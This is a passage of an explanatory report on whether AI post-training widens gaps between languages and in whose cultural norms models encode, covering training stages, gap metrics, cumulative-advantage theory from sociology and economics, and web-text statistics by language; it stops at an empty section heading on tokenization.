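# Cumulative advantage in AI post-training: gaps between languages and in whose norms models encode

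## How a language model is trained and what counts as a gap

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. During post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, people's judgements and other feedback. Both stages draw far more on some countries and languages than on others, and most of all on English. The finished models often serve speakers of other languages less well.

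Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* gives a clear example. In 2025 the organisation's linguists, who work with refugees and asylum seekers, joined Taraaz, a nonprofit research group, to test three widely used models with the kinds of questions refugees ask. The resulting dataset, Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), contains 655 evaluations built from 120 prompts and pairs English with Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. One request described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss in someone who could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. Every run in a language other than English produced a list of herbal remedies. In English, Google's Gemini sometimes replaced the list with a warning about how serious the symptoms were and advice to seek professional care, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

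Pashto and Sorani Kurdish are low-resource languages, meaning that they have little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak them. It is tempting to stop there and blame the shortage of text, but the case leaves the cause open. Gemini may have met too little Pashto in pretraining, or its developers may have taught it to flag dangerous symptoms mostly in English. Nor is failure inevitable in a low-resource language. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, put matched health questions in English and Hausa to six models. The five that were small enough to run on local hardware did well in English and badly in Hausa, while the one frontier model did well in both. (The study is small, with 128 answers in all.)

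Does post-training widen the gaps that pretraining leaves? If so, does the widening compound, so that languages already ahead pull further ahead? And whose ideas of right and proper conduct do the finished models express? Answering any of these questions requires some knowledge of what happens at each stage of training and where people make choices.

### The stages of training

**Pretraining** produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Asked to name one country's capital, a base model might respond by writing the same question about another country (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers choose which text to collect and what to filter out. But *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) points out that they have less control here than in later stages, because the mix of text depends largely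 on what people have put online. English alone accounts for nearly half of web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** comes next. Developers show the base model requests paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of each answer given its request. Training usually doesn't raise the probability of the request itself, so the model learns from whoever wrote the answers. In 2022, those writers were mostly people. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe that year, used roughly 10,000 examples. Two years later Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about a million, which Lambert describes as primarily the output of other models such as GPT-4o. Choosing who writes the examples now partly means choosing a model, and a model with poor Pashto will write poor Pashto examples.

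**Reward models** turn judgements into scores. Annotators, often paid contractors, rank several answers to the same request, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains. A second model then learns to give each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, such that the probability of people preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

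A lead of 2 in score corresponds to an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Only differences in score matter, and these come entirely from the comparisons, so they depend heavily on who the judges were. InstructGPT's judges were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined learned from the judgements of GPT-4, another language model, rather than from people's.

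**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses the reward model in place of human judges, so that a person doesn't have to assess every new answer. The language model writes answers to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. Training maximises the average of $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers choose the requests, including which languages they are in. The reward model will score an answer in Pashto even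 if no Pashto reader ever judged one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new judgements on the updated model's answers and using them to refine the reward model.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses the same kind of comparisons but drops the separate reward model. For each judged pair, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the quantity that training minimises as

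$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

DPO trains the model so that the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. As before, people judge the answers. If the data contain no pairs in Pashto, DPO doesn't train the model directly on Pashto answers, so any change in them has to come from cross-lingual transfer, which is improvement in one language that results from training in another.

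**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** (also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The program compares a mathematical answer with the key, or runs the model's code against tests. Nobody's taste decides the score, though people still choose the problems and the language they are written in. This stage has grown quickly. Post-training took only about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous, and Lambert reports that the share for reinforcement learning has been rising since. A program can confirm that 17 × 23 is 391 whatever the language of the question, but there is no answer key for questions about social norms, such as whether a guest should refuse the first offer of tea.

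In practice, developers mix these steps and repeat them over many rounds. The leading companies do not publish full details, so for most of the models people use, outsiders cannot look up who judged what, or in which language.

### Two kinds of gap

Some gaps concern skill and safety, meaning whether the model understands the question, gets the answer right, and refuses or warns when it should. Here the two languages share a standard. Gabriel and colleagues scored answers in English and Hausa against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines, under which recommending chloroquine for malaria is harmful in either language. Safety usually needs more than one measure. *The Language Barrier* (2024) measures both how often answers are harmful and how often they follow the request at all. The second measure matters because a model that fails to understand a dangerous request may reply with something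 irrelevant, which looks safe if only harm is measured.

Other gaps concern norms, meaning judgements about what is right, proper or acceptable, as shown in a model's answers and refusals. Bhatia and colleagues distinguish factual questions, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", from questions that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A model's answer to the second kind can support, oppose or stay neutral. These questions have no answer key, so researchers often compare a model's answers with a survey instead. Ryan and colleagues measure how closely the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers match the distribution of answers in each country. The gap is the difference in closeness between countries. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 30% in another agree with a statement, and that a model puts the probability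 of agreeing at 55%. The model is 5 percentage points from the first country and 25 from the second, so it is closer to public opinion in the first, though this does not make it wrong.

A model can be skilled and still express another country's norms. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Iranian taxi driver who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." The offer is part of *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness, and the passenger should insist on paying. A passenger who instead thanks the driver warmly and gets out has been rude, even though the reply is fluent and friendly and would pass a general test of politeness.

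But the two kinds of gap are related. The main taarof test used English prompts set in Iran, and all five models did better when the same prompts were in Persian, so the language of a request can be a cue to which norms apply. Still, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compares models with survey answers and concludes that better language ability does not guarantee a closer cultural match. The way models handle languages internally may be one reason. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) describes research in which models map text from many languages into a shared internal space, often heavily biased towards English, and then translate back for the final output. This process could bring the assumptions of English-speaking countries into Persian along with knowledge from English. If so, a measure that narrows the gap in skill could widen the gap in norms.

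### Choosing a unit

Whether a gap has grown can depend on how one writes it down. Take a model that answers 20% of a set of questions correctly in English and 5% in a smaller language. After post-training it manages 80% and 40%. (These figures are invented.)

| Measure | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English score minus the other score | 15 points | 40 points | wider |
| English score divided by the other score | 4 | 2 | narrower |
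| Other language's error rate divided by the English error rate | 1.2 | 3 | wider |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.56 | 1.79 | slightly wider |

All four rows are correct. Speakers of the smaller language now get eight times as many right answers as before, a bigger proportional gain than English speakers had. But they also now see three wrong answers for each one an English speaker sees, up from about 1.2. The same results can be reported as progress or as cause for alarm depending on the row chosen, so a claim about a gap should state its unit, and a finding that holds in several units deserves more trust than one that holds in only one.

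The last row uses log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share right divided by the share wrong, $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are useful because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. Going from 50% to 51% barely changes the number of errors, while going from 98% to 99% halves it. Both are one-point gains, but the first raises the log-odds by 0.04 and the second by 0.70. Suppose that English rises from 95% to 99% while another language rises from 80% to 93%. The gap falls from 15 points to 6, so the other language appears to be catching up. Much of that fall occurs because English had only 5 points left to gain, and in log-odds the gap grows from 1.56 to 2.01.

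Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, and near those ends a single question can change them a lot. On a test of 100 questions, one answer is the difference between 98% and 99%. Log-odds also don't account for guessing, which puts the practical floor at about 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test. Plain percentages are a better guide to how often advice is wrong, which is what a patient cares about.

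### Persistence, amplification and cumulative advantage

Suppose that a base model scores 20 points higher in English than in Hausa. We call it persistence if the gap is still about 20 points after post-training, and amplification if one round of post-training widens it to 30. Cumulative advantage is the stronger claim that being ahead brings further gains, so that the gap grows round after round. The three are easy to confuse because they all leave Hausa speakers with a worse model.

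Testing only the finished model can't show whether a gap persisted through post-training. That requires running the same test before and after post-training, with enough questions to rule out a sizeable change. With 100 separate questions per language and scores near 50%, chance alone can move a measured gap by about 14 points either way, so a result of "no significant difference" on a test of that size is very little evidence that no difference exists.

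Showing amplification requires the same before-and-after comparison, which is difficult because base models answer questions badly in any language until they are taught the format. A base model might know 70% of the answers in English and 40% in Hausa, but give a usable reply only one time in ten. It would then score 7% and 4%, a gap of 3 points. Once post-training teaches it to reply properly, it scores 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 points, although its knowledge in each language has not changed. The ratio between the scores stays at 1.75, but the difference in log-odds also grows. This problem matters because, on what Lambert calls the elicitation view, much of post-training draws out ability that the base model already has. Researchers can reduce the problem by including a worked example in the prompt or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option. Ryan and colleagues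 use both methods, on different tests.

To tell which step amplified a gap, researchers also need versions of the model saved between steps, which developers do not always release. Meta published the base and final versions of Llama 2 Chat but not the one after SFT, so outsiders can measure only the combined effect of the steps for that model. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by running the training themselves and saving copies along the way. Even with such copies, to attribute the amplification to the language of the training data, researchers must also put the same base model through the same steps with a different mix of languages.

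Showing cumulative advantage requires data from several rounds of training and evidence, which is harder to get, that the early lead caused the later gains. A gap that grows from 10 points to 14 to 20 over three releases is consistent with cumulative advantage, but the same pattern would appear if a company bought more English feedback each year for reasons unrelated to how good its English already was. A model that works well in English may attract more English-speaking users, whose ratings then train its successor, or it may write better English examples for the next round of SFT. Formal models of cumulative advantage describe when such loops make gaps grow and when they do not. A convincing experiment would start from copies of one model, give each copy a head start in a different language, collect feedback for all of them under the same rules, and test whether the language that began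 ahead gains more in later rounds.

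## The theory of cumulative advantage and its conditions

The idea that a lead can bring further gains comes from the sociology of science. In the 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Her colleague Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given." In one of his examples, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science received a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

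Misplaced credit is unfair, but it widens a gap only if it helps the recipient with later work. Merton argued that it does, because recognition brings better facilities, and successful centres attract money and promising students. Six American universities produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later became Nobel laureates. These figures fit his account, but they would look much the same if the universities were simply good at choosing students. Twenty years later, Merton added in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that gaps widen only "until dampened by countervailing processes", and warned that extrapolating from a short period of exponential growth is misleading.

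Sociologists now use "cumulative advantage" for at least two different processes. In the first, a researcher with a larger grant than a colleague gets better results, which win a still larger grant, so the lead causes its own growth. In the second, the researcher works at a rich university that adds $10,000 every year regardless of results. The gap then grows by the same amount each year, but not because of the existing lead. English could pull ahead of Hausa in either way. English speakers have more money to spend on average, which would attract investment even if models answered equally well in both languages today.

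### What urn models show

The standard mathematical model of a self-reinforcing lead is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Early draws change the share of red balls a lot because the urn holds so few, while a single draw from an urn of 1,000 balls barely changes it. The share therefore settles, and every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Two urns that start identical can end up 15% red and 80% red.

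On average, the leader's share of the urn stays the same. If an urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, after 100 more draws it will hold 120 red and 80 black on average. The gap has doubled from 20 balls to 40, but the ratio is still 1.5. The leader's share grows on average only if the reinforcement is more than proportional. The table shows what happens if the chance of drawing a colour depends on a power of the number of balls of that colour.

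| Chance of each colour is proportional to | Chance of red with 60 red and 40 black | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of its count | 55% | Shares even out |
| Its count | 60% | Shares settle where early luck left them |
| Square of its count | 69% | One colour takes nearly every draw |

So "success breeds success" is compatible with equality, with a stable gap and with monopoly. What matters is how strongly it does so.

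We also can't tell from a record of past draws whether there was any feedback at all. Suppose someone picks a coin with an unknown bias, every bias being equally likely, and tosses it repeatedly. No toss affects any other. Yet after one head, the chance of another is 2/3, because the head is evidence that the coin favours heads. Any given sequence of results is exactly as likely from the coin as from the urn. Similarly, a language that keeps gaining may owe its gains to an early lead, or it may have had many well-paid speakers all along. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, give this as a reason to run experiments, since unobserved, unchanging factors make past and future success correlate even without feedback.

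In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price altered the Pólya urn to describe citations. In the original urn, drawing black counts as a failure and makes black more likely next time. Price thought this was wrong for scientific papers, because nothing happens to a paper when nobody cites it. In his version, drawing red (a success) adds a red ball and drawing black adds nothing. In the simplest case, each urn starts with one ball of each colour, and drawing stops at the first black ball. Out of 1,000 such urns, about 500 have at least one success, 100 have at least nine and 10 have at least 99. Real citations are similarly lopsided. Among 10,000 cited papers in the 1967 citation index, about 7,280 had one citation and 28 had more than twenty.

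Price also calculated how fast this happens. The scientific literature was growing by about 7% a year, so he expected each existing citation to bring 0.07 new ones annually, and a paper would need about 14 citations before it gained one a year. That is too slow to explain how a paper becomes famous. He concluded that other scientists judge a paper soon after publication, and that the citations it receives then usually determine its later history. At 7% a year, a paper that starts with 20 citations and one that starts with 5 would have about 40 and 10 after ten years. The gap doubles but the ratio stays the same, so most of the inequality was there at the start. If languages behave like this, the amount of text available for pretraining could matter far more than any later feedback loop.

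### When a lead locks in

Economists came to the subject through competing technologies. Many products get better or more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Producers can learn from use, as when aircraft designs improve with time in the air, and users can benefit from each other, as when a railway gains from choosing the same track gauge as its neighbours, an example in *Path Dependence*. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) modelled competition between such technologies, and his model became well known through a 1989 article.

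In the model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose, using invented numbers, that those who prefer B value it at 8 and A at 5, that the others have the opposite values, and that each past sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. At first, customers buy the technology they prefer. But if A happens to get more than 30 sales ahead, its lead adds more than 3 to its relative value, and even customers who prefer B choose A. From then on, every customer buys A. If each sale instead lowered a technology's value by 0.1, as when demand for a popular technology raises the price of its inputs, a lead of more than 30 for A would make customers who prefer A choose B, and the market would stay close to evenly split.

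The winner need not be the better technology. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* illustrates this with companies such as Facebook and Myspace. The timing of any intervention also matters. A subsidy of just over 0.1 is enough to bring back a customer who prefers B when A is 31 sales ahead, but the subsidy has to exceed 100 when A is 1,030 ahead.

The comparison with languages is limited because Arthur's customers can buy either technology but must give up the other. A person who speaks only Pashto can't switch to English because the answers are better, and improving a model's English doesn't shrink its pool of Pashto speakers. Bilingual people are more like Arthur's customers because they can ask in English when the Pashto answers are poor. Developers are too, because they have to divide a limited budget among languages.

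### Experiments that hand out early success

To separate feedback from quality, researchers can replay the same contest several times or give out head starts at random.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same music market several times in parallel. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, about a fifth of participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where every song started with zero downloads and participants could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The researchers used downloads in the group without this information as a measure of quality.

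In both experiments, song popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and it was even more unequal in the second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the true popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

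However, Salganik and colleagues tracked this inequality as participants arrived, using a standard index of how unequally downloads were divided among the songs, and found that it was fairly stable by the end. In the Pólya urn, too, feedback makes the outcome more unequal and less predictable, and then the shares settle.

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three other researchers published experiments in which they gave out success at random on four real websites. *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (Healy, 2014) describes the designs, and University College London's announcement, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), gives the main results.

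| Website | Head start | Later success | Without head start | With head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | At least one further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | Review rated very helpful after two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award to a productive editor | At least one further award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | At least one further signature | 52% | 66% |

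Chance decided who got the help, so differences in merit can't easily explain these results. On Kickstarter, the experimenters' donation raised the average number of later donations from 1.11 to 2.49, an increase of about 1.4. If every donation had that effect, funding would grow without limit, so the researchers also tested larger head starts. In a separate set of projects, 32% of those with no initial donor went on to attract funding, compared with 74% of those with one donor and 87% of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. The first donor also had a larger effect than the next three combined when measured in log-odds, adding 1.80 compared with 0.86.

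The petition result was the weakest. Petitions with the extra signatures later collected 2.32 more on average, against 1.74 for the others, but the difference could plausibly be chance. Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore posted 400 petitions of their own and gave each 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Excluding people who signed many of the petitions, the petitions that started with 5 signatures attracted 0.47 more on average and those that started with 59 attracted 0.81. The feedback was real but tiny. It took roughly 150 initial signatures to produce one more, so a lead of 54 grew to about 54.3.

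A head start can cause later success, but the size of the effect varies enormously, and it is often greatest for those who start with nothing. This is mildly encouraging for low-resource languages, since a first batch of Hausa feedback might do far more good than another batch in English. But these experiments are a limited guide. *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (Yong, 2014) quotes the network researcher Duncan Watts, who cautioned that the websites are simple compared with careers or financial markets. The experiments also tested a different mechanism, because downloads don't change how a song sounds, whereas training on users' feedback may improve a language model.

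### The loop proposed for AI

The proposed loop for AI is that better answers in a language attract more users, who bring more revenue and feedback, which the developer uses to make the answers better still. Each step can fail:

- **Better answers bring more users** only if people notice the difference and have a reason to ask in that language. A bilingual user may have settled on English years ago.
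- **More users bring more revenue** only if they pay or are worth something to advertisers. They bring more feedback only if they rate answers and the developer is allowed to keep the data.
- **Revenue and feedback go back into the same language** only if the developer budgets by language. A company could spend its English revenue on Hausa, or all of it on coding.
- **More feedback improves the answers** only while there is something left to learn from it.

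The strength of the whole loop is the product of its steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that English answers are 10% better than those in another language, this brings 5% more users and 5% more feedback, and the extra feedback improves English answers by a further 1% by the next release. The lead grows from 10% to 11%, or by a tenth of its size. If the developer discards user ratings and pays contractors according to a fixed plan, the feedback route adds nothing to the lead, however strong the other steps are.

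Even when the loop keeps adding data to the language that is ahead, the gap in quality may not grow. Suppose that each doubling of the number of judged answers adds 2 points to a test score. A language with 1,024,000 judgements is ten doublings ahead of one with 1,000, so it scores 20 points higher. If feedback accumulates in proportion to what each language already has, as in the Pólya urn, until both have twice as much, the gap in data grows from about 1 million judgements to 2 million. But both scores rise by 2 points, so the gap in quality is still 20, which counts as persistence under the definitions used for post-training. For the gap in quality to grow, the leading language would have to gain data faster than in proportion to what it already has.

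### The fixed cost of adding a language

A developer that wants human feedback in a new language has to find and train annotators, translate and adapt the guidelines, check the work and build tests. Much of this costs about the same whether the language has 5 million speakers or 500 million. The return depends on how many of them use the product and how much they can spend. Ignoring the cost of each extra judgement, the investment pays for itself if

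$$N \times s \times v > F,$$

where $N$ is the number of speakers, $s$ is the share who would use the improved product in that language, $v$ is the extra profit from each of them and $F$ is the fixed cost.

As an illustration, assume that supporting a language has a fixed cost of $2 million and that a tenth of its speakers become users. The language needs 4 million speakers to break even if each user brings in an extra $5, but 100 million if each brings in 20 cents. A language with 80 million poor speakers can therefore fail to break even while one with 5 million rich speakers makes a profit. A difference in income could cause this without any feedback.

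A feedback loop can arise when the developer estimates demand from current use. If a poor model attracts only 1% of speakers and a good one would attract 10%, the developer underestimates the return by a factor of ten. The language then gets no investment, so the model stays poor and few people use it, which keeps the estimate low. A one-off subsidy could have a lasting effect in this case, but only if it is large enough. The language with 80 million speakers would return $1.6 million on a cost of $2 million. A $300,000 grant would still leave the developer with a loss, but a $500,000 grant would make the project worthwhile.

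The fixed cost is also falling, because developers now use other models to write examples and judge answers. But this helps least in the languages those models handle worst, so languages that are already well served may gain more from the cheaper method.

### What pushes the other way

Cross-lingual transfer may be the strongest force against cumulative advantage. If training on English feedback also improves answers in Hausa, some of the money spent on English narrows the gap between the two languages, or at least stops it from widening. The amount of transfer has to be measured, and transfer may spread English norms along with skills.

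Diminishing returns help languages that are behind when all languages get similar amounts of new data. In the example above, another 1,000 judgements would add 2 points for the smaller language and almost nothing for the larger one. The benefit disappears if the larger language also gets a thousand times more new data.

Open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, let others do the post-training. A university in Kano could improve an open model's Hausa without paying for pretraining. This lowers the fixed cost, and the work no longer depends on a large company expecting a profit. Governments and charities can also pay for the work directly, including through a sovereign model, which a state or region builds or sponsors to serve its own languages, laws or interests. But both routes require money and skilled people, which are often scarce in the same countries.

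### A simple recursion

The balance between these forces can be written as

$$\text{next gap} = (1+a-c)\times\text{gap}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of the gap that the leader's advantage adds in one round of post-training, and $c$ is the share that catch-up removes. Starting from a gap of 20 points, five rounds produce a gap of about 32 if $a-c=0.1$ and about 12 if $a-c=-0.1$. If $a=c$, the gap stays at 20. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because $a$ and $c$ can change between rounds and a gap in percentage points can't grow forever when scores stop at 100%.

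The recursion also leaves out standing advantages, such as richer speakers, that add to the gap whether or not English is already ahead. Suppose these advantages add 4 points to the gap each round, while catch-up outweighs self-reinforcement, so that $a-c=-0.1$.

| Round | $a-c=0.1$ | $a-c=-0.1$ | $a-c=-0.1$, plus 4 points a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
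| 2 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 14.6 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 13.1 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 28.2 |

The first and last columns of gaps are identical after one round and only 0.4 points apart after two, but only the first shows cumulative advantage. In the last, the gap approaches a limit of 40 points and would shrink if the standing advantage went away. A widening gap is therefore not enough to show that $a$ is greater than $c$. The size of the increases is more informative, since they grow from 2.0 to 2.9 points in the first column and shrink from 2.0 to 1.3 in the last. But telling these patterns apart takes several releases and a precise test, and a growing standing advantage could produce the first pattern without any feedback.

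Random head starts would get around this problem. A developer could take 40 small languages, pay for extra feedback in 20 chosen at random, and then treat all 40 under its usual rules. Standing advantages would be about equal in the two groups. If the boosted languages started 5 points ahead and their lead grew in later releases, $a$ would be greater than $c$ for languages of that size. If the lead shrank, $c$ would be greater. The developer should also record users, revenue and new feedback in each language, because a growing lead in scores without growth in these would suggest another cause. Transfer from boosted languages to close relatives in the other group would make the comparison less clear, so it would be better to randomize whole language families.

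Such a trial would need to run for several rounds. With $a-c$ at 0.1 or −0.1, a 5-point lead would grow or shrink by only half a point in the first round. Even with 1,000 fresh questions per language in each round, chance alone could shift the measured lead by about 1.4 points between rounds. After five rounds, the lead would be about 8 points if $a-c$ were 0.1 and about 3 points if it were −0.1.

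## Counts of text and human feedback by language

Without such a trial, the easiest evidence to collect is how much training data each language has. The proposed loop works partly through data, so it helps to know how unequal the supply is at each stage and whether the inequality grows between pretraining and post-training.

### Text on the web

Most pretraining text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes regular snapshots of it. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. It classifies pages with a program that recognises 160 languages, and counts each page under its main one. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 40.6% of pages were in English, 1.3% in Turkish, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic.

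These shares bear little relation to how many people speak each language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists both figures for 30 languages, with shares from the March 2026 snapshot. The last column of the table converts those shares into pages per 1,000 speakers, assuming the March snapshot was the same size as October's.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
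|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 590 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 960 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 98 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 38 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 12 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 2,200 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 5 |

Icelandic has about 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog, partly because English dominates the web in the Philippines. The program tends to miss text in non-Latin scripts, so the true figure for Tamil is probably higher. But it would have to miss almost 99% of Tamil pages to explain the difference from German.

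Other counts of English's share of the web vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives 49.5% of websites for August. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) gives 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. Much of the disagreement probably comes from multilingual sites. A company that publishes the same text in ten languages might count as one English website, or as ten pages of which one is in English. A single page can also mix languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, 36% of Common Crawl's pages were in English only, 37% had no English, and 25% combined English with another language. Common Crawl is the most relevant count because developers train on it.

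### What developers keep

Developers filter raw web text before training, and the resulting collections differ widely in their share of English. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) compares four open multilingual collections by tokens, the short pieces into which models split text. English makes up 35% of HPLT 2.0, an earlier release from the same European project, 38% of Google's MADLAD-400, 55% of HPLT 3.0, and 78% of FineWeb combined with its non-English companion, FineWeb2.

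Some of this comes from how each project removes duplicates. To save computation, HPLT 3.0 removes near-copies of English, Russian and Chinese pages only within each web crawl, but removes copies in other languages across the whole collection. An English page that appears in ten crawls can therefore count ten times while a Finnish one counts once, so the 55% overstates the amount of distinct English text.

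The rest of the text is unevenly distributed too. Russian, Mandarin, German, Spanish, Japanese and French account for 60% of the documents in FineWeb2, and Standard Arabic for 1.3%, according to figures in *Apertus* (2025). A region's text also may not be in its own languages. In the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, at most 5% of the text that *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) assigns to the region is in local main languages other than English, so a model learns about these places largely in English.

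Few developers publish the final mix of text they train on. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collect some older figures, which put English at about 93% of the mix for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix for other models from the languages of 100,000 texts generated by each model. English's estimated share was well above its share of Common Crawl. The method assumes that a model's unprompted output resembles its training data, and only a few published mixes, including Llama 2's, were available to check this.

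### Resource classes

Researchers often summarise how much data a language has with a single label. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi et al., 2020) sorted languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. Class 0 languages have almost no labelled data, while class 5 languages have plenty of both kinds. Under a cruder rule, a language is low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. That rule gives Tamil, with 85 million speakers, the same label as Fijian, with 350,000.

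The two approaches can classify the same language differently. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) treats Swahili as a middle case because it falls below the 0.1% line but has more curated datasets than Hausa. Persian has slightly more web pages than Arabic, yet *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* describes it as short of labelled data. A language can therefore have a reasonable amount of text for pretraining but too little labelled data for post-training.

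### Mislabelled, narrow and translated text

Page counts by language are unreliable when pages are labelled with the wrong language. Oepen and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers to read random samples from HPLT 3.0 in 23 languages. They estimate that 66–75% of the documents in the Bosnian set are in another language, mostly Serbian, as are 19–31% of those in the Asturian set, which often contains Spanish. The figure is 4–11% for Yoruba and at most 1% for English. Bosnian and Serbian are so similar that the error may do little harm to a model's skill, but Spanish pages labelled as Asturian don't teach a model Asturian. Common Crawl has helped build a test of language identification covering 109 languages, which should make such errors easier to find.

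Correctly labelled text can still be very narrow. In up to 25 of the HPLT 3.0 languages, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from websites carrying the Bible. Such text is well edited, but it is a poor source for learning how people talk to a doctor or complain about a phone bill.

The share of web text that is machine-translated is harder to estimate. The HPLT readers also marked text as unnatural, but that category included keyword lists and boilerplate as well as obvious machine translation. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%, so these figures are weak evidence.

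Some machine-translated text is produced deliberately. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a trillion-token pretraining corpus translated across 36 languages, and the HPLT team also translates high-quality English documents to add text in languages that have little. This raises the token count for a language such as Basque, but the added documents are about whatever English speakers wrote about. A count by language doesn't distinguish them from text by Basque writers.

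Text written or edited by AI is a quality problem for English in particular. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 33% of English-only pages contained such text in August 2026, compared with 17% of pages without English. The two groups are roughly equal in number, but if developers discarded all pages containing AI text, pages without English would outnumber English-only pages by about 9 to 7.

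### The cost of splitting text into tokens

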